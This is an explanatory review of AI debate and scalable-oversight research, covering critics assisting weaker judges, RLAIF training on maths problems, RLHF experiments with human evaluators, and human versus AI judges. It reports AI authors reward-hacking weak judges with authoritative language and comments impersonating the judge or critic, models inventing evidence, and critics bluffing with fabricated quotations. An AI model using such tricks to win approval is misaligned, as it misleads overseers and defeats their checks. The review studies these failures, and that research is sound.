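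The first condition has good support. For the larger Qwen pairing, the critic's own verdicts had a macro-F1 of about 0.86, against 0.66 for the judge alone. For gpt-oss the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and for the smaller Qwen pairing the two were almost equal. The gap in problem-solving ability does not predict which judges gained. The stronger model solved about 8.5 percentage points more of the problems than its judge in both the larger Qwen pairing and the gpt-oss pairing, yet only the Qwen judge gained. It also isn't enough for a model to be better at checking solutions than at writing them, because that was true in all five pairings.

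A test with a stronger judge supports the same conclusion. The researchers kept the larger Qwen transcripts and replaced the judge with a model as capable as the critic. Debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. Debate scored the same as before, but consultancy scored higher because the stronger judge needed less help. An editor who already uses the best available model as a reviewer may therefore gain little from adding a second copy as a critic.

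For the second condition, the researchers had Claude Opus read transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict, and note whether the judge had checked anything itself. In the three pairings that gained, judges checked in at least 78% of cases, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge checked in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one. The smaller Qwen judge also checked less with a critic. No human tested the reliability of these labels, but the fall for gpt-oss is large enough that it would remain even if many of them were wrong.

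In a programming problem called "Construct a tree", the judge checked a critic's argument for itself. A tree here is a branching structure of *n* linked points, and each point's size is the number of points in the branch that starts from it, including itself. The program has to build a tree whose sizes add up to a given total. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, reached when every other point hangs directly from the top one, but the author's program rejected only totals below *n*. When the judge saw the program alone, it worked through the examples in the problem statement, found no error and accepted it. The critic then argued that the limit was too low. The judge worked out the minimum and tried three points with a total of three, a case that neither debater had run. The sizes came to 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so the program was wrong.

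The gpt-oss judge did not do this on another problem, "Blocked Points". The critic had correctly objected that the program failed when the input was zero, where it printed 4 instead of 1. A single line of code would have confirmed the objection. Instead, the judge drew up a table that looked like a check, wrongly stated that the program had a special rule for zero, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

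In the June account, the team is less sure that even the successful judges were checking. The larger Qwen judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it classified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Recall fell similarly in the other two pairings in that comparison. The team concludes that much of debate's benefit probably comes from the critic's better judgement, with the judge "likely just rubber stamping" it. Some fall is to be expected, though, because questions that the critic gets wrong are presumably harder for the judge too.

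This weakens the second condition more than the first. In the pairings that gained, judges who saw a critic ended up within three points of the critic's own macro-F1. This could happen if the judges checked the critic's claims carefully, but also if they copied its verdict. Because both conditions failed together in both of the unsuccessful pairings, the experiment can't show what happens when only one fails. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are a small sample and treat their explanation as a hypothesis. All of their critics came from the same model family as the judge, so critic and judge may have shared blind spots that a critic from another family would not have.

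### Sceptical instructions and further rebuttals

An easier approach is to tell the judge to be suspicious. The original instructions warned it that the author's defence was biased and told it to work through the program for itself. When the researchers removed these and related instructions, the larger Qwen judge's macro-F1 rose by about eight points on solutions shown alone or with their author's defence, but barely changed in debate. The gain from debate for this pairing therefore fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, and the researchers regard the lower figure as the safer estimate.

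Part of the problem was that a judge looking for a fault could invent one. In one debate, the author and the critic both correctly said that a program worked, but the judge overruled them because of a bug that a line in the program explicitly prevented. Critics invented faults too, objecting to correct solutions in 3.0% to 10.7% of all rounds on code. Sometimes they traced the program wrongly and repeated the faulty trace after the author had pointed out the mistake. On the puzzles they objected to correct solutions in less than 2% of rounds, perhaps because anyone can check a claim about a rule against the example grids. For gpt-oss, however, the simpler instructions made the judge worse, partly because it more often produced verdicts in an unreadable format. Neither stricter nor looser instructions can therefore be relied on to replace a good critic.

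Giving the judge more to read was not enough either. On code, the researchers tried a second consultant that wrote and defended its own solution. This made no reliable difference for the larger Qwen pairing and lowered the smaller pairing's macro-F1 by 5.6 points.

Later speeches in a debate added almost nothing. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the critic's first message gave the same verdict as after a full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. On the puzzles, the shorter format with the Gemini models cost about 13 cents per problem instead of 49. Rebuttals moved many verdicts only with the weakest judge, where they turned 104 rejections into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections without improving macro-F1. For a reviewer, this suggests asking for one careful critique and skipping the author's reply. This may not hold when authors adapt to the judge. Arcadia Alignment's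 *Debate with self play best of n optimization* selected the answers a judge rated highest, and adding a rebuttal round made the selected answers more accurate on two sets of tasks and less accurate on a third.

### When both answers are wrong

Conferences and funders often compare one paper with another, and an earlier experiment by two of the same researchers studied a similar setup. In *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight* (February 2026), Elasky and Nakasako had two models each solve the same problem and then argue about the solutions before a weaker judge. The judge gave a verdict on each solution, so it could accept both or reject both. In the comparison condition, which they call dual consultancy, each model defended its own solution without responding to the other.

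The worst results came from coding tasks with GPT-5-mini as the debaters and GPT-5-nano as the judge. The judge accepted 30% of wrong solutions when it saw only the two solutions, 39% after dual consultancy and 90% after a debate. When both solutions were wrong, its verdicts were right 62% of the time after dual consultancy and 11% after a debate.

Elasky and Nakasako suggest that a judge who watches two confident debaters answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right, while separate defences leave more of the judge's initial doubt in place. Consistent with this, dual consultancy changed only 4.6% of the verdicts the judge gave after seeing the solutions alone. Debate changed 21%, and about three-quarters of those changes were for the worse.

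By May the researchers had changed their explanation for the 90% and now attributed it to faults in many of the tasks. They had since audited BigCodeBench, the benchmark behind the coding tasks, and found at least one problem in 57% of its 1,140 tasks. One task asked for a series covering a range of dates, including both the first and last day. From 1 to 10 January that makes ten entries, but the test required nine. Both debaters produced ten and the judge reasonably accepted both answers, which the experiment would have recorded as two false positives.

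I think that faulty tests explain a good part of the result, but probably not all of it.

A faulty test tends to fail both solutions at once. Both solutions passed in 82% of rounds on these tasks, so faulty tests would be concentrated in the few rounds where both failed. However, dual consultancy used the same tests, and its judge rejected far more of these solutions. The exchange may have helped the judge see that the solutions were reasonable, or it may only have made them sound reasonable. The team has since dropped the two-solution format for the separate reason that debaters whom the judge scores individually have little incentive to engage with each other.

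The February experiment also tested a version with one solution and a critic. It did worse than consultancy in five of eight comparisons, tied in two and did better in one. The models were weaker than in the May study, and many of the coding problems were easy for them. So the later gains depend on capable models and hard problems, as well as on the format.

If the explanation about confident debaters is even partly right, ranking two oversold papers is risky. Suppose two groups both claim to have solved a task, the first with results on two datasets and the second with results on three. Each correctly points out that the other has not tested enough cases. A reviewer may decide that the second group has won the argument and accept that it has solved the task, though its only advantage is one more dataset. Telling the reviewer that it may reject both claims may not prevent this, because the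 judge in the experiment had that option too. It seems safer to check each paper's claim against its own evidence first and rank the papers afterwards.

### Narrowing the disagreement together

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, presented at a machine-learning conference in July 2026, describes a non-adversarial alternative to debate. Two strong models answer a question independently. If they disagree, each looks for the crux, the premise or step that divides them, and addresses it. After every turn, each model may keep its answer or adopt the other's. The exchange ends when they agree or after five turns, and then a weaker judge reads the transcript and answers the question. In the debate condition, each model must defend its first answer throughout.

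The researchers tested this on difficult multiple-choice questions, many at graduate level, and kept the 620 cases in which exactly one of the two models was right. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. Average accuracy was as follows.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two separate consultants | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
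| The stronger of the two models, alone | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by an average of 12.9 percentage points and did better in ten of twelve comparisons. The gain depended heavily on the models. It was 21.3 points when GLM-4.6 worked with Kimi K2 Thinking, and 4.3 when GPT-4o worked with Claude Sonnet 4. Debate was also a weak baseline here, because two consultants who never spoke to each other beat it by almost eight points. Disagreement resolution beat the consultants by about five points.

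The judge contributed very little. The two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases on every question set, and in the runs the researchers counted, the judge adopted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on whether the models settled on the right answer. Sometimes the model that started with the right answer gave it up, leaving the judge with no competing answers to choose between. On average, a judge who copied the stronger model would have done slightly better, but debate had a small advantage with more capable judges.

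The design also rules out the hardest case from the February experiment, since one of the two answers was always right. It also assumes that both models are trying to find the truth. An author who gains from a high score has no reason to concede, and might welcome an agreement that keeps the word "solves" in the abstract.

Searching for a crux could still help a critic who works without the author's cooperation. The standard case missing from both datasets in the opening example was such a crux, and so was the objection in the tree problem. That objection concerned one limit in one line of the program, and even a weaker judge could test it.

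## Training an author to win a weaker judge's approval

In the experiments with critics so far, the author did not learn from the judge's verdict on its solution, as real authors would. A researcher who gets higher scores after adding a confident summary will probably add one to the next paper, and a company can train a model directly on a reviewer's scores. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied the second case at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model to win a weaker judge's approval, with and without a critic arguing against it. Without the critic, approval kept rising after the answers had started to get worse.

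### The author, the critic and the frozen judge

The method is a form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback. A model writes many answers, an AI judge scores them, and training adjusts the model to write more answers like the high-scoring ones. Developers use AI judges for tasks without an answer key, such as summarising a long document. The risk is *reward hacking*, in which the model gains a higher score without doing the task better.

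To detect this, Kenton and colleagues chose math problems with an answer key. The problems resemble those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, and a computer can check the final answers. The researchers kept the key out of training and used it only to measure results, mainly on problems the model had not trained on.

The author was a model of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers froze so that it could not learn from its mistakes. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The author started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers chose a weaker judge because they think developers may well use each generation of models to judge the training of the next.

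For each problem, the author reasoned in private and then wrote a solution for the judge. The judge evaluated the solution eight times independently, voting each time on whether the final answer was right. The author's reward *r* was the share of votes in its favor. In the debate condition, a critic wrote a short critique of the solution, the judge read both, and the critic received 1 − *r*. One model was trained as both author and critic. In a third condition, the answer key replaced the judge, to show how much the author could improve when its reward was always correct.

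### The Matthews correlation coefficient

A rising reward could mean that the author is solving more problems or that the judge is catching fewer mistakes. To tell these apart, Kenton and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with the answer key, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let *A* be the number of right answers that the judge accepts and *R* the number of wrong answers it rejects, as in the formulas for macro-F1. Let *F* be the number of wrong answers it accepts and *M* the number of right answers it rejects. Then

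MCC = (*AR* − *FM*) / √((*A* + *F*)(*A* + *M*)(*R* + *F*)(*R* + *M*)).

The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth, and −1 for one that is always wrong.

In an invented example, an author gives 700 right answers and 300 wrong ones. Early in training, the judge accepts 630 of the right answers and 60 of the wrong ones. The numerator is 630 × 240 − 60 × 70 = 147,000 and the denominator is about 211,900, so the coefficient is about 0.69. Later, the author gives the same mix of answers but presents them more persuasively, and the judge accepts 680 of the right answers and 240 of the wrong ones. The numerator is then 680 × 60 − 240 × 20 = 36,000 and the denominator is about 124,300, so the coefficient falls to about 0.29.

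The judge's approval rate has risen from 69% to 92%, although the author is no better at mathematics. The judge used to accept one in five wrong answers and now accepts four in five. Its accuracy has fallen less, from 87% to 74%, but that is only four points above the 70% it would score by accepting every answer.

The coefficient is closely related to the earlier formula for judge accuracy in consultancy. If *a* and *b* are again the shares of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, *p* is the share of all answers that are right, and *q* is the share that the judge accepts, then

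MCC = (*a* − *b*) × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *q*(1 − *q*)).

In the example, *a* − *b* falls from 0.70 to 0.17. The coefficient also falls when a judge starts to reject right answers, which a persuasive critic could cause. Kenton and colleagues treated any decline in the coefficient during training as a sign of reward hacking.

### What the author learned without a critic

When the author was trained only to win the judge's approval, its reward kept rising. Its accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined, while the judge's MCC fell steadily. A developer without an answer key would have seen only the rising reward and would not have known when to stop training.

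Kenton and colleagues found that the author used authoritative language, relied heavily on mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared that the problem was flawed. It also added commentary written as if it were the judge's or the critic's own assessment, although this condition had no critic. Such commentary appeared in about 90% of solutions 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, often just repeating the author's steps.

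In one example from late in training, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile over the day, in order, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The author assumed that letter 9 always arrives next and is typed first in the afternoon. The order then depends only on which of letters 1 to 7 remain, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders.

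But the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or might receive it after typing some of the older letters. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can go in any of *k* + 1 places in the order or be absent, and adding up all the cases gives 704. The author followed its wrong answer with many assurances that the logic was sound, some written as if by the critic or the judge. The judge restated the assumption about letter 9 and accepted the answer, even though the text, like that of an oversold paper, contained everything it needed to find the mistake.

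The tricks also carried over to new problems. The gap between rewards on training and held-out problems was much smaller when the rewards came from the judge than when they came from the answer key. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a model can generalise more easily when learning to convince a judge than when learning to solve mathematics problems. They suggest that a judge has much the same weaknesses on every problem, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. If AI reviewers are similar, an author who finds wording that persuades them in one paper could reuse it in a paper on another topic.

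Two simple remedies made things worse. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led to faster reward hacking, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. This test was preliminary, but it is another reason to be wary of ranking papers side by side. Making the author write in short numbered steps lowered the peak accuracy and made the later decline steeper.

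Testing a judge beforehand also may not show a developer what an author will exploit. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a small model that learned to write moral arguments from an automated judge's preferences. The model became more decisive without showing better judgement. The judge's overall preference had agreed most often with its preference on rhetoric when the arguments were written by people, but the judge's overall score for the trained model's arguments followed logic more closely than rhetoric.

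### Human evaluators and missing evidence

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier and better-known experiment that tested whether training models for approval can mislead people. The researchers used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which an automatic reward imitates human ratings, to train small models on two tasks, answering questions about the QuALITY stories and writing programs. For the stories, they tried one reward model based on ratings for that task and another based on general preferences between chatbot answers. Programs earned a reward if they passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with a few simple tests.

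The researchers then had people evaluate answers from before and after training, using 250 questions per task. For the stories, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to check each answer and its supporting argument against the text. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to check each program and could run it on their own tests.

Training raised human approval by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points on the stories and by 14.3 points on the programs, but barely changed how often the models were right. The human judges' false-positive rate and overall error rate both rose.

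| Task and reward | False positives, before → after | Errors, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific ratings | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Both the trained and untrained versions of the story model invented evidence, but the trained version's inventions were more convincing and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read. One of its programs passed every test the human evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but programs like it often failed the evaluator's first test.

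The experiment has a serious flaw, however. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code and found that the training cut off the stories so early that, by their estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. So the author usually had no way to find the right answer, and the reward model, which was given none of the story, had no way to recognise it.

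Chandna and colleagues repeated the story experiment with general preferences. When they restored the full stories, switched to a newer model and let it reason step by step, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. Accuracy no longer fell during training even when they cut the stories again but kept the other two changes, so the missing text was not the only cause of the original result. They did not repeat the other two experiments or the human evaluations. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers defended the limited information as part of a realistic evaluation, though they did not mention it in their paper.

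The human error rates in the table still describe how those models affected those evaluators, but they are weak evidence about ordinary training, where developers would try to give both the author and the reward model the relevant text. This objection doesn't apply to the mathematics experiment. Both the author and the judge had the whole problem, the author did improve at first, and the judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems unaided.

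An advocate may not keep to the evidence it is given. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small models to act as prosecutors in cases from London's Old Bailey court, with a fixed list of evidence for each case and a larger model as the juror. The prosecutor's reward depended mainly on how far the juror's stated probability of conviction rose over three exchanges. After training with a juror that started at 10%, the prosecutor invented more than six claims per case, up from about one. It also misrepresented the listed evidence much more often, which is closer to overselling.

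Scepticism made the problem worse in this experiment. One of the trained prosecutors invented evidence in 73% of cases after training with a neutral juror, and in nearly all cases after training with an initially doubtful one. The same model played the juror and counted the inventions, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. Honest tactics such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, but the reward didn't distinguish them from dishonest ones. Wei and colleagues got the best results when they combined guidance on acceptable tactics, a few honest examples and penalties for dishonest tactics. An AI reviewer that is simply harder to convince could have a similar effect on authors, unless it also checks claims against the evidence and marks down overstated ones.

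### What the critic preserved

Adding a critic to the mathematics training kept the judge's MCC stable for much longer. The author's accuracy levelled off instead of collapsing. The peaks on held-out problems were as follows.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key, but that is only about two percentage points, based on three training runs without a critic and four with one. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that the critic's peak is really higher, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they counted several answers to the same problem as independent. The steadier accuracy after the peak matters more in practice, since a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.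 However, training with a critic took longer to reach peak accuracy, partly because the researchers had to slow the learning to keep it stable.

The author also behaved better. It stopped impersonating the judge, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. In one answer, it looked for the smallest possible value of an expression, which required a certain equation to have three positive solutions. The condition it used for this was necessary but not sufficient. The critic pointed out in under 100 words that the equation had only one real solution at the author's supposed minimum. This ruled out the answer, and the judge rejected it.

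Arnesen and colleagues saw an early version of this contrast in 2024, when they compared trained debaters with trained consultants on the QuALITY stories. They repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to prefer speeches that made their judge more confident in the model's side, without telling the model which side was correct. The debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the share of cases in which the consultant convinced the judge rose from 36% to 50%. Only the debater's improvement came with higher judge accuracy.

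The debater learned to produce evidence. By the end of training, it was quoting 96% more words from the story than at the start. The consultant was quoting 70% fewer, though that trend was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated its first. The debater's new skills also worked on a judge it had not trained with. Across versions of the debater, win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98. The correlation for the consultant was 0.51, so it seems to have learned the peculiarities of the judge it trained with.

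Arnesen and colleagues suggest that unsupported claims are less effective when the judge can also see a better-supported case. A second case helped their judge almost as much as a full debate, even when neither advocate answered the other. Including a second case may also change which skills an author has reason to learn.

### What the critics learned

The critic in the mathematics experiment was under the same pressure as the author and also learned to exploit the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured wordy arguments. The author's accuracy collapsed during that training, according to a blog post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The main experiments therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised longer ones. The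 limit worked, but it can keep a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. Kenton and colleagues now expect critics to exploit the judge unless the rules of the debate prevent it.

Even with the limits, the critic mixed useful objections with poor ones. It pointed out steps that the author had skipped, but it also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. The researchers had tried instructing it to confirm correct solutions, but this made no difference by the end because conceding would have lowered its reward. When the researchers told the author to give wrong answers, training gradually overrode that instruction too, and the author learned to solve the problems.

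In a further experiment, the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than fifty words, and the critic became less honest. It often bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the author had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the author reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable, although the replies also became shrill. With a reply, the author was nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and a single critique. The normal judge gained nothing from a reply. The earlier advice to skip the author's reply may therefore be wrong when a weak reviewer faces a critic it cannot check.

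Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained an author and a critic on mathematics problems with a weaker judge. The author's accuracy rose again, but the critic learned to make harsh, spurious objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. When the critic had two turns, it learned to agree with a solution in the first and attack it in the second, after the author's final reply. The problems in Wells and colleagues' study were easier, and the model could already solve most of them before training. With few real errors to find, a critic has to invent objections to win, which may help explain why the results differ.

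Brown-Cohen and Kenton are fairly relaxed about dishonest critics. They want the critic to act like a highly motivated attorney, attacking the solution as strongly as possible whether or not the solution is right. After training, they keep only the author's first answer, so a false objection is still useful if it pushes the author towards better solutions. They are less happy with the capital letters and the demands for a particular verdict that they found in the transcripts.

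This defence applies to training but not to peer review, where an editor uses the critique to decide on a particular paper. An invented flaw could get a sound paper rejected, and the author may have no chance to answer it. A critic trained with rewards for winning would need at least as much checking as the paper.

Training a critic to persuade the judge of the truth was hard. The researchers froze the author and used the answer key to train critics. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge's votes were too erratic or too hard to change. So a critic may correctly classify a solution as wrong and still fail to convince the judge, which limits how much better critics can help a fixed reviewer.

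### Whether the critic has to learn as well

Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N to imitate training, which also let it strengthen the author and the critic separately. For each of 28 questions, the researchers generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker judge then estimated the probability that each solution was correct. The researchers strengthened the author by favouring the solutions that the judge rated highest, and the critic by favouring the critiques that most lowered a solution's rating.

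Without a critic, selecting more strongly for the judge's approval on programming problems raised approval but lowered the author's accuracy, much as in the mathematics training. On the ARC puzzles, stronger selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so selecting for a weak judge's approval does not always make an author less accurate. Adding an ordinary critic removed the decline in accuracy on the programming problems. Choosing the most damaging critiques made essentially no further difference, although with so few questions the researchers could have missed a small effect.

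A more damaging critique isn't always a better one, as one programming problem shows. The task was to find the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a tree, and the author proposed a simple formula. Two critiques tested it on a tree with a centre and two end points, where the formula gives 6. The first critique also arrived at 6 and found no fault there, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. The second said the true average was 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

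The average is actually 5, because the walk reaches one end in a single step and then needs four more, on average, to reach the other. The formula and both critiques were wrong, but the second critique's error led the judge to the right verdict. Selecting for persuasiveness would favour the second critique whether or not its arithmetic was correct.

Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about whether the critic needs to learn. In their preliminary experiments, critics that were not trained alongside the author worked no better than having no critic, and sometimes worse. They give few details, so the comparison is uncertain, but a difference in method could explain much of the disagreement. Best-of-N selects among answers to one question at a time, so, as Arcadia Alignment acknowledges, a trick found on one question cannot carry over to the next. In the mathematics experiment,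 by contrast, the impersonation spread to almost every solution. An untrained critic may be enough against an author who picks the best of several drafts, but not against an author that has learned from thousands of verdicts by the same reviewer.

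## Human and AI judges on unfamiliar scientific claims

Reviewers usually have opinions about a field before they open a paper, and some of those opinions are wrong. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recorded what human and AI judges believed before hearing any advocate, then measured how often debate or consultancy improved their answers. Debate helped the human judges and had mixed results for the AI judges, but the contrast is less clear than the title suggests.

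### Ten topics and two levels of belief

The questions cover ten developments that most people know little about: supersonic aircraft, 3D-printed organs, controlled nuclear fusion, quantum computers, civilian spaceflight, mirror images of biological molecules, embryo models made without sperm or egg, exascale supercomputers, pictures of black holes, and planets around other stars. For each topic, the researchers wrote one true and one false general statement. They then chose ten narrower subjects within each topic and wrote a true and a false statement about each, which made 100 pairs.

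The general and narrower statements fit together. For example, the false general statement about supersonic aircraft is that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. In a narrower pair about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one is that it paid for exploratory research and then decided such flights were not viable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft don't exist will probably choose the false one. The human judges' general and narrower answers matched about 67% of the time.

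No outside experts checked the statements, and at least one is arguable. The "true" general statement on bioprinting is that 3D printing has enabled people to fabricate human organs. Whether that is true depends on what counts as an organ, and a strict reviewer might call it oversold.

Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, played every advocate. In a debate, two copies defended the two statements for three rounds of up to 100 words per turn. Each copy's arguments had to be consistent with the general statement on its side. In the debate about American policy, one advocate therefore cited Concorde, the airliner that entered service in 1976, while the other argued that a government cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist. The advocates had no quotation tool, so the judge often had to choose between two unsupported assertions. In consultancy, the judge heard one copy and could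 question it.

### What debate changed for people

Carro and colleagues analysed 507 judgments from people they recruited online. Each person chose a general statement, then chose a narrower one and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. After a debate or a consultancy, most answered the narrower question again.

Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Of the 92 judges in debate, 19 switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four did the reverse. Accuracy stayed about the same in consultancy, going from 51.25% to 48.75%, as 16 of the 80 judges switched to the right answer and 18 switched away from it. But average confidence rose more in consultancy (from 57 to 73) than in debate (from 58 to 68).

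Debate helped most when judges started with the false general belief. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, which is still worse than guessing. Among judges who started with the true general belief, accuracy rose from 62% to 70%.

The 16-point gain probably overstates the effect. The debate group happened to start ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more mistakes to correct, and the nine-point gap between the two groups' final accuracies could easily be chance with so few judges. Two other groups also read debates before discussing them, and gained 11 and 4 points. Across all three debate groups, the accuracy of the 324 judges rose from about 48% to 59%. This gain of about ten points is still useful, and it is based on more people than the 16-point figure.

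After the debate, the researchers asked another group about a different subtopic to see whether people had learned something about the topic as a whole. Their accuracy was 58%, not reliably better than chance.

### AI judges with more knowledge and less room to improve

In the AI experiments, eight models made more than 75,000 judgments. The table compares the five larger models, before and after debate, with the first group of human judges. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

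| Judge | Accuracy before → after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% → 57.6% | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% → 90.40% | 13 of 30 | 2 of 168 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 6 of 14 | 0 of 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 10 of 16 | 11 of 180 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 8 of 27 | 11 of 171 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% → 78.95% | 5 of 28 | 17 of 162 |

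The change was statistically significant for people but for only one of the five AI models in the table, GPT-5.2. Claude Sonnet 4's fall had a *p*-value of .068, just above the conventional threshold of .05, so it could be due to chance.

Comparing the gains directly is unfair to the AI judges, because a judge that starts at 85% cannot gain 16 points. These models started high because their training data probably contained the answers. A fairer measure is the share of its mistakes that each judge corrected. GPT-5.2 corrected 43% of its mistakes and abandoned 1% of its right answers, compared with 35% and 11% for people. The two Gemini models also did better than people on both measures. These shares rest on very few mistakes, and each model saw every debate twice, with the order of the arguments reversed. Still, the results don't support the general claim that people correct their judgments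 and AI models do not.

But a high starting point can't explain why Claude Sonnet 4 got worse. Its accuracy also fell after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%, a significant drop. The instructions may be partly responsible. The first question asked which statement was correct, whereas the final prompt told the judge to use only its prior belief and the arguments, not its general knowledge. A judge that obeyed would have set aside the knowledge that had made it accurate.

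All three smaller models (roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters) became less accurate after debate, though only Gemma's drop, from 72.3% to 47.5%, was significant. Much of the error came from the order of the arguments, as these judges seem to have favoured whichever one they read first. Llama was right 83% of the time when the correct side came first and 42% when it came second, compared with 68% and 27% for Gemma.

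### Giving an AI judge a false belief

To bring the starting points closer together, the researchers also used the prompt to tell each AI judge to believe one of the two general statements, the false one in half the cases. The five larger models then started between 50% and 54%.

With more room to improve, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 50.3% to 60.1% accuracy and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%. Both gains were significant and not far from the ten-point gain in the combined human groups. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 barely changed on average. For GPT-5.2, this was because two opposite changes nearly cancelled out. Debate raised its accuracy from 86% to 99% when the assigned belief was true, and lowered it from 17% to 6% when the belief was false.

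A different weakness of this comparison is that the prompt told the judge to respond "authentically" from the assigned belief, but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that these instructions may conflict. A model that kept the false answer may have been following the first instruction, whereas a person who is really mistaken has no such instruction. A better test would use questions that AI judges get wrong about half the time without being assigned a false belief.

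Consultancy affected these judges differently. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when its assigned belief was true, and rose from 11% to 21% when that belief was false. It apparently deferred to the single advocate, whatever its assigned belief. An author who oversells could mislead an AI reviewer with sound general views in the same way.

### Why AI judges did better on COVID-19 claims

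*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reached a more hopeful conclusion about AI judges. It recruited 68 people, half with mainstream and half with sceptical views on COVID-19, to assess claims about topics such as masks and treatments. GPT-4o played the advocates and was the main AI judge. Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. After a debate, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time when it judged without a persona. It reached 78.5% when its prompt included a human participant's background and opinions and the debaters knew these details. In the paper's conference version, people also judged climate claims, and debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 percentage points across the two subjects.

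Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. The 78.5% is accuracy after a debate, which doesn't by itself show how much the debate helped. In the newer experiment, the larger AI judges without assigned beliefs also beat people on accuracy after a debate, scoring 79% to 96% against people's 58%. That experiment's pessimistic conclusion about AI judges is about how much debate improved their accuracy.

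Judges with assigned views reached 78.5% on COVID-19 but only 51% to 61% on the ten topics, probably mainly because the researchers assigned the views differently. On the ten topics, a judge told that supersonic aircraft don't exist can hardly accept that the United States banned them, and 87% of first answers matched the assigned belief. The COVID-19 personas instead listed a person's age, politics and other details, with yes-or-no opinions on questions such as whether the virus was man-made. Those opinions often didn't settle the particular claim being judged, so GPT-4o could still use its background knowledge.

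The COVID-19 advocates also had web sources to cite, including misinformation for the false side, and judges could question both advocates between rounds. On the ten topics, the advocates had no sources and judges only read the debates. Khan and colleagues' AI judges also became less accurate when advocates could not quote. Opus 4.5 was also a stronger advocate than GPT-4o, which may have made false statements on the ten topics more convincing.

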